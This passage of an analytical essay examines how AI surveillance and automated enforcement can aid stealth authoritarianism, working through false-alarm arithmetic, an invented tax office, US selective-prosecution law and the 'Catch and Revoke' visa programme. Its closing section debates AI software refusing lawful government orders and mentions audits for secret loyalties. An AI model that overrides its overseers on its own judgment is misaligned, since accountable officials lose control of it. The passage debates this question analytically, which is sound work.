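Sania and colleagues expected the features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies but report no clear split. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notices a partial one in their results. Information control and pre-emptive repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that existed mainly on paper were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones. Six systems are too few to establish whether democracies and autocracies differ in this way. The researchers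 looked only for features that help authoritarianism and left those that restrain it to later work. Like Varol's examples, their cases show what can happen but not how often it does.

Their most useful finding here is that the harm did not depend on advanced AI. In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has detained Uyghurs on a huge scale, the police gained a great deal by combining data from cameras and databases in a policing platform, which used simple rules to decide whom to detain.

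The evidence on whether surveillance reduces protest is thinner. Tokson refers to early evidence that fewer people protest once public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance, but does not say how many fewer. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study of China by Martin Beraja and three co-authors, is evidence about an earlier generation of systems. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that people in China still protest, even though they are the most digitally surveilled population in the world. Surveillance may still be preventing other protests there, which nobody could count.

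### The problem of false alarms

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI will disappoint rulers who use it to predict dissent. A system that scores people for risk flags everyone above a threshold. A low threshold flags many innocent people, who become resentful, while a high one misses real opponents.

Because active dissidents are rare, even an accurate system will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The police can either ignore most of the alerts or harass thousands of innocent people.

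Anastasopoulos and Lian believe this leads governments to tighten control and then suddenly loosen it, which they call "threshold whiplash". During the Covid pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red health code that determined whether they could travel or leave home. Mistakes and unexplained restrictions added to public anger. Protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of the rules. It also detained or pressured some protesters. The health codes are a good example of a rigid threshold causing trouble, but they are weaker evidence about AI because they were part of an unpopular lockdown policy that was also straining the economy.

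Better models can't remove the trade-off, but they can make it much less severe, so the paper's claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic is too strong. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, it would produce about ten false alarms alongside the ten real threats, and the police could easily check twenty people. Cheap AI could also do some of the checking, which would ease the backlog from human review.

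Better models would do less to weaken their other arguments. People who know that a system is watching for certain words or routes will change them, so last month's data becomes a poor guide. Local officials hide unrest or exaggerate threats, depending on what their superiors want to hear. A more capable model might detect some of this, but its data would still come from people with good reasons to distort it.

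The objection matters less for stealth authoritarianism than for mass prediction, because a government rarely needs software to identify its main rival. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for identifying people the state already has in mind. Flags are also more reliable when the offence is common. If nine in ten drivers have broken the speed limit, a 99% accurate system will be right about 99.9% of the time when it flags a driver as a speeder.

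One of their own examples shows how this can work. In 2022, when people in Henan province tried to protest over frozen bank deposits, local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them travelling. The officials already knew whom they wanted to stop and had a public health rule that let them do it. They were caught because healthy depositors could see that their codes were wrong. Selective prosecution for real tax offences would have been harder to expose.

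### Whether leaders would still need stealth

Two further conclusions follow from putting Varol together with the writers on AI, though none of them draws either one in these terms.

AI may make stealth easier, but it may also make it unnecessary. In Varol's account, a leader who represses people openly risks his own army turning on him. If Tokson and Davidson et al. are right about automated forces, that risk would shrink, and a leader might not bother with years of tax cases against opponents.

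The order in which the technology arrives probably matters. Auditing accounts and drafting charges is office work, which software can take over without robots, whereas an army without soldiers would need a great deal of new hardware. That suggests a period in which AI helps stealth authoritarianism more than rule by force. Iran shows how much force still depends on people. It installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions protested across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have passed 30,000.

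A government with a fully automated army would still have foreign reasons for stealth, such as avoiding sanctions and attracting investment. Surveillance might also reduce the need for visible force, because a government that breaks up opposition early would face fewer mass protests.

Varol's concept fits the leaders of AI companies poorly. A chief executive has no elected office to lose, so turnover between political parties can't measure how entrenched the executive is.

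Some of the methods look similar. Davidson and colleagues describe how a company's leader could resist limits on the company's power by hiding its size behind subsidiaries or using political influence to delay new rules. Antitrust cases often take years anyway, and in the United States a monopoly is legal unless the company has behaved anti-competitively. But a company that lobbies against a regulation may simply think the regulation is bad, and no event equivalent to a lost election shows that the company has gone too far. A more useful test would be whether elected governments can still regulate the company, break it up or buy from someone else.

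Stealth authoritarianism does apply when a company helps an incumbent, for example by supplying the software that picks which taxpayers to audit. An observer should still examine the incumbent's hold on office, and the company is one of the agents he relies on.

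## Judging a suspect case and choosing safeguards

A single tax charge or visa decision rarely reveals its purpose, so an observer has to find out how officials decided on it and how it affects the opposition. Neither Varol nor the writers on AI set out a procedure for this. The five questions below combine their arguments and are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to answer.

1. Which power are officials using? Warning signs include vague wording, wide discretion, and penalties that also happen to push someone out of politics.
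2. Who chooses the targets? It may be a career official, a minister or a piece of software. If it is software, someone still decided what it looks for and who sees the results.
3. Do officials spare similar people? "Similar" here means people who did much the same thing, with evidence about as strong, but who don't oppose the government.
4. Who can review the choice? A court may be able to decide whether a defendant is guilty but not why the prosecutor picked that defendant.
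5. Does the incumbent become harder to remove? A measure can be unfair, or even illegal, without changing anyone's chances of winning an election.

A defendant's guilt doesn't answer any of these questions. One bad answer isn't enough to decide the case, since many laws written in good faith are vague. The comparison with similar people usually helps most to distinguish abuse from ordinary enforcement. A general rule such as an electoral threshold has no individual targets, so the comparison is between the parties it shuts out and those it lets in.

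### An invented tax office

Suppose a country has 10,000 firms and its tax office audits 300 of them, or 3%, in a year. Fifty firms give money to the opposition. If donating made no difference, the office would audit one or two of those fifty (1.5 on average), but it audits twelve. If each firm had a 3% chance of an audit, the probability of twelve or more audits among the fifty would be less than one in ten million.

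The tax office explains that it concentrates on large firms because they owe more. Of its 300 audits, 250 were of the country's 1,000 large firms, so each large firm had a 25% chance of being audited. Forty of the fifty donors are large firms, so we would expect about ten of them to be audited. The ten small donors add almost nothing to that. The actual number, twelve, is only slightly higher, and chance alone would produce twelve or more over a quarter of the time.

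So the donors' size explains the number of audits, but not who decided to concentrate on large firms, or when. If the ministry adopted the policy just after learning that most of the opposition's donors were large firms, the policy itself looks suspicious. An observer should also check whether auditors fined donors more heavily than other large firms for the same mistakes.

Now suppose the office gets an AI system that can check every firm's accounts. It finds violations at 6,000 firms, including 30 of the 50 donors, so donors break the rules at the same rate as other firms. The office still has staff for only 300 cases, one for every twenty violators. It charges all 30 donors and picks the other 270 cases from the remaining 5,970 violators, who each have less than a 5% chance of being charged.

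| | Cases | Donors among them | Donors expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, compared with all firms | 300 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Audits, compared with firms of similar size | 300 | 12 | about 10 |
| Charges after AI screening, compared with all violators | 300 | 30 | 1.5 |

Every charge against a donor rests on sound evidence, and an honest judge could convict all thirty donors. The selective enforcement shows in the office's record of the 5,700 violators it left alone. Nobody could have compiled that record before the screening, because nobody knew whether the firms that had never been audited had broken the law.

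To be useful, the record has to show how much each firm owed, how strong the evidence was, and who decided not to proceed. Otherwise the office can say that the other 5,700 violations were trivial. The office could also avoid creating the record by running the software only on the fifty donors, so an outside body would need a log of every search as well as a list of the results.

### Why American defendants rarely win this argument

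The leading American case on such comparisons is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). The defendants, charged with crack cocaine offences, said that prosecutors had selected them because they were Black, and asked for the government's files. The Court ruled that a claim of selective prosecution requires proof of both discriminatory effect and discriminatory purpose. Even to see the files, defendants must first produce credible evidence that the government could have prosecuted similar people of other races but did not.

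Rory Little, in *Selective and vindictive prosecution*, describes the difficulty as a "Catch 22", because the evidence defendants need is often in files they can't see. The defendants in *Armstrong* had shown that all 24 people charged in a set of local cocaine cases were Black, and that was not enough. Little cites Stephanos Bibas, now a federal judge, who wrote in 2009 that the last successful claim based on race appeared to date from 1886.

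The rule is strict because prosecutors can't bring every case and judges are badly placed to rank their priorities. If a bare accusation were enough to open prosecutors' files, guilty defendants would routinely make one. Courts therefore presume that prosecutors act properly.

The same test applies when defendants say that prosecutors picked them for their politics. Robert Rundo, a founder of a white supremacist group, faced charges over violence at political rallies. A lower court dismissed the case because federal prosecutors had not charged far-left activists who also fought there. The appeals court reinstated the case in *USA v. Rundo*, where Judge Milan Smith (2024) explained that defendants must compare themselves with named individuals who match them "in all relevant respects" apart from the protected speech. The activists whom Rundo named had not organised training or repeated their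 attacks, and the evidence against them was weaker.

Rundo also noted that every defendant charged in the district under the same riot law was allegedly a white supremacist. Smith replied that such figures don't rule out innocent explanations. The size of the firms caused the same problem in the tax example. The court had also never treated the timing of a prosecution as a sign of bad motive, so the suspicious timing of Khodorkovsky's prosecution would have counted for little there.

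Some claims do get further. In a 1972 case that Smith describes, a man named Steele had campaigned publicly against the census and then refused to fill in his form. He found six other people who had refused on principle without campaigning, and prosecutors had not charged any of them. This showed that the campaigning was the difference, and the court overturned his conviction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2016) granted part of a request for files in a drug case. According to a copy of the ruling published by the ACLU of Northern California (2018), all 37 people arrested under a city programme were African American.

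The donors in the tax example would lose if they relied on the twelve audits, because their comparison ignored the size of the firms. After the AI screening, they could follow Steele and name firms of the same size that owed as much and were spared. But they would need credible evidence of those firms before a court would order the government to hand over the list. A leak might supply that evidence, though a law requiring the tax office to publish anonymised figures on the violators it spares would be more reliable. The donors would still have to prove the motive.

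Proof of motive is rare, but two prosecutions in 2025 offered some evidence of it. In a social media post, President Donald Trump urged his attorney general to charge James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general, who had sued him for fraud. The prosecutor in charge resigned under pressure after career staff reportedly expressed misgivings, and a White House assistant with no prosecutorial experience took over and obtained both indictments. Trump said his motive was justice, not revenge. Little thinks Trump's own statements look like a "smoking gun".

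The courts never decided whether he was right. A judge ruled that the new prosecutor could not legally indict anyone, so there was no need to rule on motive, as Bloomberg Government's *Comey, James Case Dismissals Don't End Political Prosecutions* (2025) explains. In Varol's terms, a president who publicly names the people he wants charged has given up much of the benefit of stealth, and a more careful one would have left less evidence. Trump had claimed selective prosecution in 2023, as had Hunter Biden in his own case, and PolitiFact notes that both claims failed.

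### Catch and Revoke

Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (March 2025) described a State Department programme called "Catch and Revoke". AI would help officials review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and find people who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. *‘Catch and Revoke’ Program Takes Off*, by the law firm Jackson Lewis, gave an early count of about 300 revoked visas.

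The government relies on a 1952 immigration law that lets the secretary of state revoke the visas of foreigners considered a threat. A senior official told Axios that ignoring publicly available information about visa applicants would be negligent. Officials also said they had examined 100,000 student records and found that the Biden administration had revoked no visas over arrests or suspensions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said people who support terrorist organisations threaten national security, according to The Jerusalem Post.

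Critics answer that the programme punishes opinions. Abed Ayoub, head of the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee, told Axios that the government was policing speech with faulty technology. A post that merely looks "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for revocation, and software or a hurried reviewer could easily misread anger about the bombing of Gaza as support for Hamas.

So far the critics have won most of the main rulings. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* tracks a lawsuit the institute brought for academic associations. After a two-week trial, Judge William Young found in September 2025 that officials had a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizen students and academics over pro-Palestinian protest, and that they meant to chill such speech. He held that this violated the First Amendment, and in January 2026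 he set the policy aside. The appeals court has suspended a part of his order that helped the associations' members quickly challenge changes to their immigration status. The government filed its latest brief in October 2026, and the court has yet to hear argument.

A second judge, Noël Wise, ruled in August 2026 that policies of deporting foreign students over their speech were unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). The government won on procedure in the case of Mahmoud Khalil, a leader of protests at Columbia University. An appeals panel ruled 2–1 that he must go through the immigration courts before a federal court can hear his constitutional claim, according to First Amendment Watch.

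Those rulings are mainly about deportation, but a suit by three labour unions challenges the surveillance used to find targets. The government argued that the unions had no standing to sue, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. In October 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case, Femia (2026) announced for the unions' lawyers in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*. The ruling lets the case go ahead but doesn't establish that the surveillance is illegal.

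The power used is the easiest of the five questions to answer here, because the law is public and very broad. It is less clear who chooses the targets. Normally a consular official decides whether to revoke a visa after hearing of an arrest or suspension, but in this programme the department goes looking for people. The Intercept (2025) reported that the exact tools were still secret when the unions sued in October 2025, so outsiders couldn't check what the software classified as support for terrorism.

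To find out whether officials spared similar people, a researcher would need the posts that reviewers saw but did not act on, including posts praising violence by other groups. The trial before Judge Young produced evidence of officials' purpose, which is usually much harder to get.

Courts can review the programme, but a student may be in detention or abroad by the time they do. Individual students, unlike the associations, may also be unable to fight deportation by claiming selective enforcement. In a 1999 case involving Ayoub's organisation, the Supreme Court ruled that people in the country unlawfully generally can't make that claim, and a student whose visa the government has revoked may fall under that rule.

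The case for calling this stealth authoritarianism is weakest on elections. Noncitizens can't vote in federal elections, so removing them takes no votes from the opposition. The programme could still weaken organisations that oppose the government. According to EFF, the digital rights group that represents the unions, members reported changing what they post, most often criticism of the Trump administration, and taking less part in rallies. One member was too afraid to report a wage theft claim. These reports were gathered for a lawsuit and don't show how common the fear is.

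The programme is not very stealthy either. In a fact sheet, the White House told foreigners who had joined "pro-jihadist protests" that the government would find and deport them. Two judges have found that the government unconstitutionally punished speech, which is serious even without the label. The label would fit better if the government extended the same searches to citizens who work for the opposition, or if fear among noncitizens were visibly weakening the unions.

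### Which safeguards catch lawful abuse

The invented tax office is a hard test for a safeguard, because every case it brings is lawful when taken alone.

Tokson mainly proposes that American courts use the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, against AI surveillance before it becomes entrenched. After someone reported a crime, police could review past camera footage, but only of places or people obviously connected with the crime. Courts or legislatures might limit such searches to serious crimes and forbid the AI from generating its own crime reports.

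A similar rule for taxes would stop the office from compiling its list of 6,000 violators, so it could no longer pick freely among them. The country would also lose an efficient way to catch tax evaders, along with the record that exposes favouritism. The ban makes more sense where nobody can stop the government from hiding the record. A tax ban would probably need new legislation, since Tokson writes about cameras and police robots, and firms already have to send the tax office their accounts.

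Tokson also suggests local civilian boards that could decide which crimes AI may police, review complaints, and approve or reject whole programmes. A board that only handled complaints would miss the abuse, because each donor who complained would be guilty. A board that could demand figures on everyone the office spared would have a good chance of catching it, as long as the incumbent didn't appoint its members.

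Davidson and colleagues designed their safeguards mainly to prevent coups, and some of them do little in this case. They want developers to audit AI systems for secret loyalties, but the tax office's software has none and does what the office asks. Law-following AI might refuse an explicit order to put opposition donors first, since the American constitution forbids choosing defendants for their political speech. But an official who already knows the thirty names can ask for those files without giving a reason.

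Their rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests goes further, and part of it is testable. An inspector could change only the donations in a firm's file and see whether the firm moved up the software's ranking. This test would catch software that used donations directly, but not software that used a stand-in, such as an industry in which most firms support the opposition. It would also do nothing about an official who ignored the ranking.

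Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. In the tax example, a second company's system could make its own selection from the same accounts. If the two selections included very different numbers of donors, the difference would need explaining.

The simplest protection for the tax office would be a lottery. The office could sort violations into published bands by seriousness, decide how many cases to bring in each band, and draw the firms at random. If donors were spread evenly across the bands, one or two would face charges in a typical year. Officials would lose some useful freedom, such as going easy on a firm that had confessed, but they would have a strong defence against accusations of bias. An outside body would still have to watch the draw and keep the log of searches, because a dishonest office could tamper with either.

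None of these safeguards is permanent. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but argue that a leader acting alone couldn't remove others, such as government oversight or terms of service that a developer enforces technically.

### Who may refuse a lawful order

If a company's contract with the tax office forbids using its software against political opponents, and the software then refuses a request, the company has overruled officials who answer to an elected government, while voters can't remove the company's executives. Leaving the judgment to the AI doesn't solve this, because people at the company trained it to judge that way. The refusal could also be mistaken and protect a donor who did evade a large amount of tax.

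One reply is that governments have always depended on people who could refuse. A prosecutor may resign or a contractor may decline the work, and few people would call either a tyrant. Refusing to help with a case is also a much smaller power than being able to bring one, because the government can still bring the case by other means.

The comparison with a prosecutor is weaker than it looks. When one prosecutor refuses, a colleague can take over, but if a whole government runs on one model, every copy is likely to refuse at once for the same reason. Having several providers therefore protects the government from an overbearing company, as well as the public from the government. But it also lets a government determined to go after its critics look for a company that won't question its requests.

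A better answer is to give the company less to decide. The legislature could write the ban on partisan use, so that the company enforces a public rule instead of its own view of legitimacy. For lawful orders that look suspicious, the software could carry them out but send a record to a court or independent inspector with the power to stop the case. Software should refuse outright only when an order is plainly illegal or its improper purpose is explicit. This leaves the difficult judgments with people who can be publicly identified and legally removed, but it fails if the incumbent already controls the court and the inspector. A company's refusal may then be the only check left, even though nobody elected the company.
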